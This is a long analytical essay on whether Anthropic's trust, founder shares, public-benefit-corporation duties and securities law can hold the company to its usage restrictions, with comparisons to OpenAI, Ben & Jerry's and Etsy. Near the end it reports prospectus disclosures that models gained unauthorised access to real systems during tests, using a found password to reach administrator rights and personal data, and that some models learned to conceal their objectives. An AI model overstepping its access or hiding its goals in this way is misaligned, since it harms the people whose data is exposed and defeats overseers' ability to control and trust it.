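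A founder who gives away 98% of their shares still has a say in the Class F vote. The Class F share ends only after the jointly owned company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If only three remained, two of them could direct a majority of the general vote while owning very little of Anthropic.

Once the Class F share ended, Class A holders would elect three directors and could pass shareholder proposals, which would give them far more influence than outside shareholders have at Meta or Alphabet today. The trust would still elect the other four directors, and Mowshowitz concludes that the trust would then run Anthropic. His conclusion is roughly right for decisions the board makes, but Delaware law would still require shareholders to approve most mergers and charter changes.

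### The trustees and their directors

The trust has five seats, and four were filled at the time of the listing. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Anthropic says in its filing that the trust is meant to include expertise in AI safety, but none of the four is mainly known for it. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

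Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Anthropic describes this as selection "in consultation with" the company. Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. If the other trustees decide whether to renew a trustee's term, short terms could make that trustee reluctant to disagree with them.

In *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), law professor Kevin Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character" of five people. He also notes that the founders helped pick the first trustees. This could preserve the founders' aims, but it makes the trustees less obviously independent of the managers they are supposed to check.

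*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists three experienced executives as the directors the trust had chosen by October: Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft. The pseudonymous writer loops inferred that the trust had appointed Liddell, since Anthropic didn't say in its announcement. The fourth seat had been empty since a director resigned in May.

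By leaving the seat empty, the trust gave up its majority, since the board then had three directors from the trust and three others. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive could break a tie if he was also a director and had no conflict of interest. According to a chart Zinner based on the final prospectus, one of the trust's four seats also requires additional approval. If that approval must come from the founders or the rest of the board, the trust can be sure of choosing only three of the seven directors.

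### Dropping a ban at Anthropic

Suppose a government offers Anthropic several billion dollars a year to help it monitor its own population, and Anthropic would have to drop its ban on that use to accept the offer. The table shows what each party could do.

| | Start the change | Block it | Reverse it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | Yes, with a new policy or an exception | Yes | Yes, subject to any signed contract |
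| Board | Yes, by instructing managers | Yes, by majority vote | Yes, subject to any signed contract |
| Trust | No, but it can advise | Only by replacing directors | Only by replacing directors |
| Founders, as shareholders | No, but they elect three directors | No | No |
| Employees, as shareholders | No | No | No |
| Public shareholders | No, but they can request it in a proposal | No | No |

Managers can change the usage policy most easily, because they don't need a shareholder vote. As chief executive, Dario Amodei could approve or reject the contract. The founders' influence over restrictions thus comes mostly from their jobs. Their Class F share stops public shareholders from replacing the three directors they choose, but it doesn't protect Amodei from a majority of the board.

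The board could forbid the contract or dismiss him. If all seven seats were filled, the trust's four directors could do either on their own. They would have to find out about the contract first, and a narrow exception for one customer might never come up at a board meeting. The Responsible Scaling Policy is better protected in this respect, because the board has had to approve changes to it.

The trustees themselves could not veto the contract. Popular AI reports that Anthropic's filing explicitly denies them authority over day-to-day management and strategy. They could advise against the deal and, if the board ignored them, replace the four directors they had elected. That would be a drastic response to one contract, and finding four suitable people willing to join the board during a dispute could take a while. If Anthropic had already signed, the new directors might have to break the contract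 or wait for it to expire.

Loops notes that under the pre-listing charter, Anthropic had to notify the trust before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. This notice would give the trustees time to act through their directors. A similar duty to notify them before making major exceptions to the usage policy would help them much more than the power to replace directors afterward.

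Public shareholders could file proposals for Anthropic to take the contract or for the ban to be restored, but they could not force either change. Both sides would face the same holding periods and the founders' majority, so the structure blocks investors who want stricter rules as well as those who want looser ones.

A guardian's control of the board doesn't guarantee that a company keeps its commitments. A non-profit board was in charge when OpenAI dropped its blanket ban on military use. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in the same month that the LTBT gained its right to elect four directors, though the company kept its two limits on military use. The trustees may have thought the promise to pause was a mistake, in which case they were doing their job.

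### Who can override the trust

Before the listing, changing the trust's powers seemed to require a very large majority of shareholders, 85% according to earlier reports. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of an older charter, found that changing those powers in the charter also required the approval of 75% of the board. On a board of seven, that means six directors, including at least three of the four chosen by the trust.

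By October, according to loops, the charter itself gave other shareholders no way to override the trust. They could convert the Class T share into an ordinary one only with the trust's consent and the approval of large majorities of several share classes. Loops concluded that any power to dismiss the trustees must be in the trust agreement, a separate contract. Anthropic had not published that agreement or the Voting Agreement, which might oblige the trust to elect particular directors. Loops thought both documents might be published as part of the listing.

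Mowshowitz, who read the October filing for the listing closely, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the LTBT. Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure requires substantial agreement among several parties. These accounts are compatible, and Mowshowitz's would also explain why Anthropic created a class of employee shares that carries votes on only a few matters. But his conclusion is one commentator's reading of a complicated filing, so it is less certain than the size of the founders' vote.

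Public shareholders almost certainly cannot remove the trust by themselves. If removal still required 85% of the general vote, they would need the support of the founders, who hold more than half of that vote. If it now requires the consent of founders and employees, public shareholders may have no part in the decision.

An override by insiders could help or harm a restriction. The founders and staff could keep the ban on mass surveillance if the trust's directors tried to drop it, but they could also overrule the directors for blocking a contract worth billions. In the contract case, most employees would have to think about the value of their own shares, so public shareholders might influence the decision by bidding the shares up or down, even without a vote.

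A bigger concern is that founders might be able to dismiss the trust with the support of people who work for them. The trust exists partly to supervise Anthropic's managers, several of whom are founders, so this power would give the trustees a reason to avoid a serious confrontation. That reason would be weaker if more employees had to agree. Requiring a large majority of staff would be a real safeguard, at least while staff care about the company's purpose as much as they seem to now.

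### Ben & Jerry's

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School think a guardian can also fail by using its power. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, they argue that guardians who can override investors may hurt the investors and also bring about the opposite of what the guardians wanted. Gioino (2026) describes their paper in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*.

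Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission. The board chose its own successors and could override Unilever on matters related to that mission. Disagreements stayed private for two decades. In 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract.

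Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold pension fund holdings worth almost $1 billion in total. Unilever's market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion over the following months. In 2022 Unilever overrode the board and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. Unilever later separated its ice cream business from the group.

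The directors clearly failed in their aim, since the licensee had a temporary contract before 2021 and permanent rights afterwards. How much they cost investors is harder to judge. Unilever's shares fell 8% in the first week and more than a fifth over six months, but some of the later fall had other causes, including investors' dislike of its bid for GSK's consumer health business in January 2022.

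The case also supports a different conclusion from the one Fried and Reiter draw. Unilever's override, not the directors' announcement, gave the licensee its permanent rights. The directors lost because Unilever bypassed them, so stronger protection against the owner might have saved their decision. Fried would answer that no owner tolerates losses of that size for long, whatever it has signed, and that directors whom Unilever could have dismissed would never have started the dispute.

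### OpenAI's board in 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI was a non-profit whose directors controlled a profit-making subsidiary. On 17 November they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and investors put heavy pressure on the board. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

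Fried told Gioino that the directors "achieved the exact opposite of their mission, as they saw it". They had decided that Altman couldn't be trusted to run a safe company, but he is still at OpenAI and the directors who worried about safety have left. Prominent safety researchers later left as well, some of them to start competing companies. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, two senior OpenAI figures, founded new labs without a guardian.

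An independent review, however, found that a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board led to the dismissal, rather than concerns about safety, Stokel-Walker reports. Former directors testified that Altman had misled them in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Musk lost in May 2026. If the review is right, the episode is a poor example of guardians pushing safety too far, since any board may want to dismiss a chief executive it doesn't trust.

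The dispute over Altman's dismissal is a much better example of how little legal power helps a board when the staff side with the chief executive. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, and nobody outvoted them. They backed down because controlling the company would have been of little use if all its researchers had left. If Mowshowitz is right about Anthropic, its employees would have a formal vote in a dispute of this kind, which would be more orderly than a threat of mass resignation but would also favour the chief executive.

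### The OpenAI Foundation's powers

In October 2025, OpenAI's commercial business became a public benefit corporation, and its non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, with 26% of the business's shares. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the Foundation keeps the power to appoint and remove every director of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were involved because they must ensure that a charity's assets serve its purpose.

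The agreement also covers the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The committee can require changes to OpenAI's safety procedures and can block a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Normally, an internal group assesses a model's risks, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. The committee can therefore overrule Altman on a release, a more direct power than the LTBT has.

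The committee's power to halt a release might not help with a hypothetical surveillance contract, because a government could buy access to a model that OpenAI had released months before. The committee could argue that a customer's use of a model is a matter of safety procedures, but OpenAI's managers could reply that it is a commercial decision. The Foundation could still replace directors, as the LTBT could at Anthropic. It could even replace the whole OpenAI board, and no founder would have the votes to stop it.

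The Foundation's independence is the weaker part of the arrangement. Nearly all of its directors also sit on the board of the business, and Fried says Altman selected the current board. The Delaware attorney general's review recorded that Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, attends the business's board meetings but cannot vote.

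The Foundation could also profit from loosening OpenAI's restrictions. The LTBT's trustees have no stake in Anthropic, but the Foundation would own about $325 billion of OpenAI at the $1.25 trillion valuation the company sought in December, before counting dilution from new shares. If dropping a restriction made OpenAI $150 million more valuable, the Foundation would gain about $39 million to spend on charity. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who serve on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still considers the settlement stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit mostly handing out grants.

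### Should investors be able to dismiss a guardian?

Fried and Reiter preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's because they understood that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust and remove its directors. Fried said investors would rarely have to use this power, because trustees who know they can be dismissed will push the company in a certain direction but back off before they provoke a revolt. He reasoned that this also protects the mission, because trustees who avoid a disastrous fight keep their positions and influence.

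The October filing undermines that preference, because if founders and employees now hold the override, outside investors have lost the protection that Fried valued. Anthropic's insiders own a lot of stock, about $20 billion for each founder at the offering price, so they would notice a disaster on the scale of Unilever's. But they are more committed to the company's mission than a typical fund, and the founders intend to give most of the money away. They would probably let the trust impose costs that outside investors would block.

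Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explained that the company had insulated the trustees from any financial interest so that they could balance the public's interests against those of shareholders. Giving investors an override works against this purpose. If trustees back off whenever investors object strongly, they will defend restrictions that cost the company little, which hardly need defending, and give way on expensive ones such as a ban on mass surveillance.

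Fried can reply that a trust with no override would be worse, because nobody could remove trustees who turned out to be foolish or corrupt. Trustees choose their own successors, so a bad group could last for decades. He advises judging a structure by the successors it might get rather than by its current members. This is a good argument for having some override, but it doesn't show that investors should hold it, because a court or a state attorney general could remove bad trustees without having money at stake.

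There is too little evidence to settle the question. Gioino reports that only three companies have given guardians the power to override investors, and Anthropic's trust has not yet had a public fight with either its founders or its shareholders. The other two arrangements failed, but the circumstances of each case may explain why. Unilever bought a brand with a political mission, and OpenAI's board dismissed a popular chief executive with little preparation. If a trust quietly persuaded managers to turn down a contract, the record would not show it.

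OpenAI's listing may provide a clearer test. Fried told Gioino he would not be surprised if OpenAI had trouble going public at a reasonable valuation because of its structure and asked the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement. The company has since cut the valuation it is seeking from private investors. If the attorneys general agree to such a request, OpenAI will have weakened the Foundation to attract public shareholders before they have bought any shares.

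## What benefit-corporation duties require

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must consider more than their shareholders' returns. The duty covers every director, including those not chosen by a trust or foundation. It gives a board a good legal defence for turning away profitable customers, but it has forced boards to do very little so far.

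### Three interests without weights

Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific public benefit named in the charter. The law does not rank or weight these interests.

Under its charter, Anthropic's public benefit purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The earliest version, from 2021, referred instead to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement", as Willison (2026) found in Delaware state documents. Neither version mentions surveillance or weapons.

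Suppose again that a government offers Anthropic billions of dollars to help monitor its own population. The people under surveillance are materially affected, so the directors must consider them. But the directors could reply that the revenue would pay for safety research. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company's founders believe it can lead on safety only if it also leads commercially. A board that shares this belief can argue that almost any large contract serves the mission. A charter that named a narrower benefit, such as protecting people from mass surveillance, would make that argument much harder.

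### What a board may refuse

Unlike the directors of an ordinary company, a PBC's directors can keep a costly restriction even if they don't expect it to pay off in the long run. In the earlier invented example, where a restriction makes a lab $150 million poorer, they could admit the loss and still keep the restriction because of the harm it prevents. Anthropic similarly says the PBC form gives its board "legal latitude".

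A Delaware court first ruled on these duties on 29 July 2026, in *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*. MPower Financing, a private PBC that lends to students, was running short of cash. A committee of independent directors hired advisers, looked for other offers and then accepted financing from two existing lenders, whose stake could rise from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued, saying the committee had not looked hard enough for a better deal.

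When an ordinary company sells control, its directors must seek the best price reasonably available for shareholders, a rule known as *Revlon* after a 1986 case. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) explains that a Delaware court held that the rule does not bind directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), because a duty to maximise the price is incompatible with their duty to balance shareholders' interests with other interests. A PBC's board can therefore turn down the highest bidder if it expects that bidder to drop the company's restrictions on harmful uses.

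Law professor Stavros Gadinis gave Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run the site. Directors of a public benefit corporation would have had more room to refuse. This matters little at Anthropic for now, since nobody can buy control without the founders, but it would matter more if the founders' special share ended.

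### Who can sue

Customers, employees and people harmed by a model can't sue a PBC's directors for striking the wrong balance. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to anyone merely because they have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can enforce the balance.

The plaintiffs must own at least 2% of a private company's outstanding shares. If the company is listed, $2 million worth of shares is enough when that is less than 2%, as it is at any company worth more than $100 million. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*, put Anthropic's value at $1.6 trillion after its first week of trading, and 2% of that is $32 billion.

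At the offering price of $83, the number of shares needed is:

$2,000,000 ÷ $83 = 24,096.4, or 24,097 shares

The number falls as the share price rises. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed at just over $97 on their first day. That price lowered the number to about 20,600.

| Company | Test that applies | Approximate stake needed |
|---|---|---|
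| Anthropic while private, at its May 2026 valuation of $965 billion | 2% | $19.3 billion |
| Anthropic after listing | $2 million | $2 million |
| OpenAI while private, at the $1.25 trillion it sought in December | 2% | $25 billion |

Anthropic's listing cut the cost of qualifying to sue to roughly one ten-thousandth of what it had been. Plaintiffs may also combine their holdings, which sponsors of a shareholder proposal can't do, so 80 people with $25,000 of stock each would be enough. This part of the law has no minimum holding period, so a group that bought in the offering could meet the threshold immediately, though it would have to wait until November 2027 to file a proposal. If the group sued in the company's name, its members would also need to have owned shares when the directors made the challenged decision.

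Going public therefore made Anthropic's duty much easier to enforce in one respect. Shareholders can use this enforcement right to seek stricter restrictions, but they can also use it to seek looser ones, because the board must also weigh their financial interests, which were the basis of the MPower plaintiffs' complaint.

Morley and colleagues describe another possible route. When Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, it allowed shareholders to enforce the trust's purpose, which mirrors the company's, if they had held a large enough stake for long enough. Those terms date from 2023 and may have changed before the listing.

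### What a plaintiff would have to prove

The statute protects a director's decision about the balance if it was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A plaintiff has to show that the decision failed at least one of these conditions.

A challenge under the third part has almost no chance of succeeding. In the MPower case, the court read that part as a ban on corporate waste, which in Delaware law means giving away the company's assets for practically nothing. A contract that brings in billions of dollars isn't waste, however harmful it is, and neither is refusing to sign one if the directors had a sensible reason.

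A plaintiff would also have difficulty showing a conflict of interest. Under the statute, owning the company's shares does not by itself give a director a conflict when weighing profit against the public benefit. An Anthropic founder with $20 billion of stock could therefore vote on the surveillance contract. The plaintiff would need to show a more specific conflict, such as a director's stake in the customer.

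A plaintiff's best chance is probably to show that the directors were uninformed, for example, that they approved the contract without asking how the government would use the model. The MPower plaintiffs tried a version of this argument and lost. They accepted that the committee was independent and challenged only its search for better offers, not how it had weighed the public benefit and the interests of the people affected. A plaintiff who showed that a board had ignored those interests would have a better case. Greco and Guarnera advise boards to record in their minutes that they considered shareholders' financial interests, the public benefit and the people affected, which can make this claim much harder to win.

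The protection covers directors' decisions. If a manager granted an exception to the usage policy and the board never discussed it, the directors could hardly say they had made an informed decision. But the plaintiff would have to show that the board should have been involved, and no court has said how far a PBC's directors must supervise individual customers.

### What a court could order

A plaintiff who won would be unlikely to get money from the directors. Delaware companies can excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for bad faith or disloyalty. Under the PBC law, failing to balance the three interests is neither bad faith nor disloyalty unless the director had a conflict or the charter says otherwise. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco note in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that the judge thought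 a standard clause excusing directors from damages would have protected MPower's committee.

A company could use the charter exception to bind itself by treating a failure to balance as bad faith. Directors might then have to pay damages, and they would take the duty much more seriously. But they might also become too cautious to approve anything controversial, and good candidates might refuse to join the board.

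The court could still issue an injunction to stop a board from signing the surveillance contract until the directors had properly considered the people affected. It is much less likely to tell them what to conclude. If the board looked at the evidence and approved the contract again, the plaintiff would have gained a delay and some publicity.

No Delaware court has yet ordered a PBC to do more for its public benefit. Simmerman and colleagues report that there was no direct case law on the form before July 2026, thirteen years after Delaware created it. The lack of cases doesn't prove that PBCs behaved well, since most were private and few shareholders could meet the 2% ownership requirement for suing. In the first ruling, the judge dismissed the claims before trial, which will not encourage many more suits.

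### The report to shareholders

A PBC must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The report must give the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company has done.

This looks like the kind of report that shareholders at Amazon and Microsoft tried and failed to get, except that the board chooses what to measure. Anthropic's directors could set an objective about publishing safety research and never mention how many customers the company had cut off for misuse. Experts interviewed by ABC News thought the company had wide leeway in judging its own success.

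The law doesn't require an outside audit, or even publication, though a company can commit to both in its charter or bylaws. Gadinis (2026), a Berkeley Law professor, argues that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery". The statute already allows a bylaw requiring an outsider to check the enforcement of use restrictions, which would be a modest start.

### How a company stops being a PBC

A company drops benefit-corporation status by removing the public benefit from its charter or by merging into an ordinary company. Delaware used to make this harder. According to Delaware General Assembly records, the original act gave appraisal rights to some shareholders who objected to a change of status, which let them demand cash for their shares at a court-set price. A guidebook from AALS (2021), the association of American law schools, has an appendix on when the old rules required a two-thirds vote.

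Delaware repealed these special rules in 2020, so the ordinary rule for charter changes now applies. The board proposes the amendment, and holders of a majority of the voting power must approve it, unless the charter sets a higher threshold. The repeal made it easier for a company to become a PBC or to stop being one.

At Anthropic, the founders can block the change with their majority of the general vote. The trust's directors can block it earlier by refusing to propose it, if they hold a majority of the board. Public shareholders can't propose the change, and they can't stop it if the founders and the board agree. If Mowshowitz is right that insiders can overrule the trust, they could also remove the directors' ability to block the change, though they have shown no sign of wanting to.

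The OpenAI Foundation appoints all of OpenAI's directors, so it can prevent a proposal from reaching shareholders. The attorneys general of California and Delaware would probably object as well, since they agreed to the 2025 restructuring on the understanding that the business would be a PBC. They can act without owning shares because their power comes from charity law and their agreements with the company. That makes them more credible enforcers than shareholders, who must overcome the statute's protection for directors. Anthropic was never a charity and has no equivalent enforcers.

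Musk's lab, xAI, began in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had ended this status by May 2024 without announcing the change. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for allegedly abandoning its mission to benefit humanity.

Public shareholders can't have pushed xAI to drop its benefit-corporation status, because the company was private and Musk controlled it. The change also explains little about xAI's later deal with the Pentagon, since a benefit corporation's board could have accepted the same terms after a short discussion. xAI mainly gave up the obligation to explain itself and a legal excuse for refusing business it seems to have wanted.

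### Etsy and the private label

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, is the usual example of a company that investors pushed away from its social commitments. It was a certified B Corp, which is different from a PBC. B Lab, a non-profit, certifies companies that meet its social and environmental standards, and can withdraw the certification. A PBC gets its status from its charter and doesn't have to pass any test of its conduct. Certification doesn't change what directors owe shareholders, so B Lab also requires companies to adopt a legal form that does, where one exists.

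Etsy was a certified B Corp when it went public in 2015, but it was legally an ordinary Delaware corporation. By 2017 its shares were well below their offering price, and a hedge fund, black-and-white Capital, was publicly pressing it to cut costs and consider a sale. The board replaced the chief executive in May, and the company cut more than a fifth of its jobs that year. In November Etsy said it would not become a public benefit corporation, and its certification ended.

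Investors clearly influenced the change of management and the cuts. Their influence on the certification is less direct, because converting to a PBC would have required a two-thirds vote at the time, which Etsy might have lost. PBC status would have given the old directors a better legal argument for resisting the hedge fund, but it would not have stopped shareholders from voting them out.

The French food company Danone shows that the legal form does little to protect managers whom investors want to remove. In June 2020, its shareholders voted by more than 99% to write social and environmental goals into its articles, under a French law similar to Delaware's. Nine months later, after activist funds complained about poor returns, the board dismissed the chief executive who had championed the change, though Danone kept the legal status. An AI lab under the same pressure could keep its stated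 mission while new managers loosened its usage policy, unless someone other than ordinary shareholders chose the board.

### Listed PBCs and the votes on conversion

Few PBCs are listed in the United States, and the others are far smaller than Anthropic. ABC News names the glasses maker Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva. Their missions rarely require them to turn down a contract worth a large part of their revenue, so their record provides little evidence of how investors would react if Anthropic's mission required it to do so. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

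Veeva listed as an ordinary company in 2013 and became a public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2021, after its board proposed the change and shareholders approved it overwhelmingly. Shareholders at Facebook, Alphabet and Salesforce voted on similar proposals that year, but their boards opposed the change and each proposal won only a few percent of the vote. Founder control explains part of the result at Facebook and Alphabet, but not at Salesforce, which has one vote per share.

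These results are close to the support for the proposed facial recognition ban at Amazon and far below the support for a study of the technology. Some investors may also have thought the conversion unnecessary because directors of ordinary companies already have so much discretion.

ABC News notes that shareholders tend not to prefer the PBC form because it gives the board more power. But they apparently accept it when managers recommend it, as at Veeva, or when the company is attractive enough, as the demand for Anthropic's shares suggests. Investors will probably tolerate a lab that goes public as a PBC, but they are unlikely to make a listed lab become one against its board's wishes.

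## Disclosure and shareholder lawsuits

Under benefit-corporation law, Anthropic's directors could approve a harmful contract after one careful discussion, and shareholders would have little ground to sue. Securities law gives shareholders a separate claim based on what a company tells investors. If a listed lab says it forbids a use while its managers knowingly allow it, people who bought its shares may be able to sue for fraud if the price falls when the truth emerges. That threat could lead a lab to enforce its rules more carefully or to promise less.

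### What investors have to prove

Most American securities fraud suits rely on Rule 10b-5, an SEC rule against deceiving people who buy or sell shares. A listed lab might publicly say that it does not let governments use its models for mass surveillance, although its managers know that one ministry is using them that way. If a newspaper reported this and the share price fell from $100 to $90, investors who had bought at $100 would need to prove every element in the table.

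| Element | What it means here | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| False or misleading statement | The lab said it did not allow the use | Its policy may have mentioned exceptions |
| Materiality | A reasonable investor would have cared | One contract may be a tiny part of revenue |
| Intent | Whoever made the statement knew it was false, or was reckless | Perhaps only the sales team knew |
| Reliance | Investors bought because of the statement, or at a price that reflected it | Usually small, because courts presume it for widely traded shares |
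| Loss | The shares lost value | The price may not move |
| Causation | The price fell because the truth came out | Other news may explain the fall |

Intent is often the hardest element to prove. Since 1995, investors have had to present facts that strongly suggest intent before they can demand a company's internal documents. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that intent must explain those facts at least as convincingly as any innocent explanation. In practice, the investors in this example would need a leaked message or a former employee who had warned management, so their suit would depend on journalists and staff.

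If $4 of the $10 fall came from poor results announced the same day, each investor could claim at most $6 a share. On 50 million affected shares, the maximum would be $300 million. The company and its insurers normally pay, so part of the money moves from current shareholders to people who bought while the price was inflated, and none goes to the people under surveillance.

Section 11 of the Securities Act sets a stricter rule for the prospectus, making a company liable for a material misstatement even if it made an honest mistake. But buyers can recover only losses below the offering price. If a lab offered its shares at $83, someone who paid $97 on the first day of trading and sold at $85 would recover nothing under this law. Buyers must also show that their shares came from the offering, which gets difficult once insiders' older shares are trading too. They have at most three years to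 sue.

### Promises too vague to rely on

A company sued over a statement usually argues first that no sensible investor would have relied on it. Courts call such statements "puffery", and they often treat corporate ethics codes this way.

Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after an inquiry into a harassment complaint found that he had filed inaccurate expense reports. Investors sued, arguing that the company had advertised its high ethical standards. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 2017 because an ethics code is "inherently aspirational", meaning that it describes how people should behave and does not promise that everyone does.

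Companies have less protection when they make factual claims. The coal company Massey Energy told investors that safety came first and cited its low injury rates. In 2010 an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 people. A judge let the investors' suit proceed, and it settled for $265 million.

The closest comparison with a lab's usage policy is a security statement that the software company SolarWinds published on its website, mainly for customers. SolarWinds said it enforced strong passwords and limited employees' access to its systems. After hackers used its software to break into government agencies, the SEC sued, alleging that the company's staff knew these assurances were untrue. In 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case, including the parts about press releases and blog posts, but allowed the fraud claim over the security statement to proceed. The SEC dropped the suit in 2025, so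 no court decided whether the statement was fraudulent. The ruling still suggests that a lab can face a fraud claim over a policy it wrote for customers.

A lab can therefore almost certainly say "We build AI responsibly" without legal risk, but saying "We do not sell to customers who use our models for mass surveillance" is risky if its managers know of such a customer. Anthropic's Usage Policy falls between these because it tells customers what they may not do, and a customer's violation doesn't make the policy a false statement. Anthropic also discloses that it may make exceptions for selected government agencies. Investors would have a much stronger case if a lab made a false and specific claim about enforcement, such as that it suspends every account it catches breaking a rule.

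### Closer enforcement or vaguer promises

A lab can reduce its legal risk by doing what it says or by making its statements less specific. Evidence from other industries supports both possibilities.

The best evidence that disclosure improves conduct comes from mining. A 2010 American law required listed mine owners to include their safety violations in their financial reports, even though the regulator already published the same records. Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners did not have to report to investors. Violations and injuries fell by roughly a tenth relative to the other mines, and productivity fell slightly, which suggests that the owners put more effort into safety. The owners could not respond by reporting more vaguely, because the law specified what to report and inspectors counted the violations. AI labs have far more freedom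 to choose what they disclose about misuse.

Where disclosure is voluntary, companies often respond to lawsuits by disclosing less. Rogers and Van Buskirk examined 827 American securities suits over companies' disclosures and found that the companies gave investors less information afterwards. Bourveau, Lou and Wang found that companies disclosed more after their states made derivative suits harder to bring. But Houston, Lin, Liu and Wei, who studied rulings and other legal changes that affected fraud suits, found that companies issued fewer earnings forecasts when the threat of a suit fell. All three studies mostly concern financial news. Investors notice when a company withholds such news and may punish it, but few would notice if a lab deleted a sentence about surveillance.

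Climate promises are a closer match, since companies choose whether to make them. In 2022 the consultancy South Pole, which sells climate services and so has an interest in the subject, surveyed about 1,200 companies with climate targets. Roughly a quarter did not plan to publicise their progress beyond the minimum, and fear of greenwashing claims is a likely reason.

AI labs have also made their promises less specific, for reasons that may be unrelated to lawsuits. Google replaced its list of forbidden applications with general principles after two decades as a public company. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that Anthropic still promised to pause development when it was worth $183 billion, but had dropped the promise by the time it was worth $380 billion, before it filed paperwork to list its shares. It doesn't claim that the valuation caused the change.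 A securities lawyer would have favored dropping the promise, because investors could easily have proved a breach, but Anthropic gave competition as its reason and there is no evidence that legal risk played a part.

A law can make it harder for labs to avoid accountability by being vague. California's SB 53, which took effect in 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic endorsed the bill, noting that developers must be accountable for the commitments in their frameworks or face fines. California can enforce the law even if a lab's share price hasn't fallen. But each lab writes its own framework and can word it cautiously, and the law concerns catastrophic risks, so it does little to reinforce bans on domestic surveillance.

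### What Anthropic told investors

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the risk section of Anthropic's prospectus has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Long warnings are partly a legal defence, because investors can't easily complain about a danger the company warned them about.

That defence fails if the company describes a danger as hypothetical when it has already happened. In 2019 Facebook paid the SEC $100 million for telling investors that someone might misuse its users' data, even though it had known for more than two years that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained such data improperly. A federal appeals court later let a similar suit by investors proceed.

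Anthropic seems to have learned from such cases, since it disclosed several problems that had already occurred. Four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. Mills reports that in one case a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, then changed settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to avoid oversight.

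Anthropic's statements about its safety commitments are much more guarded. It told investors that its models' abilities may advance faster than its capacity to develop and test protections for them. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also said it may become worse at measuring whether its models behave as intended, because some have learned to conceal their objectives. After these warnings, an investor would struggle to argue that Anthropic had guaranteed safe models, but could still sue over a specific false statement about who uses them.

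Anthropic warned that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the court cases end, and that customers might delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra contractual protection. Public shareholders therefore bought shares knowing that the company had turned down a government and that this could hurt its business. If the share price falls because of a similar refusal, they can hardly claim that Anthropic hid the risk.

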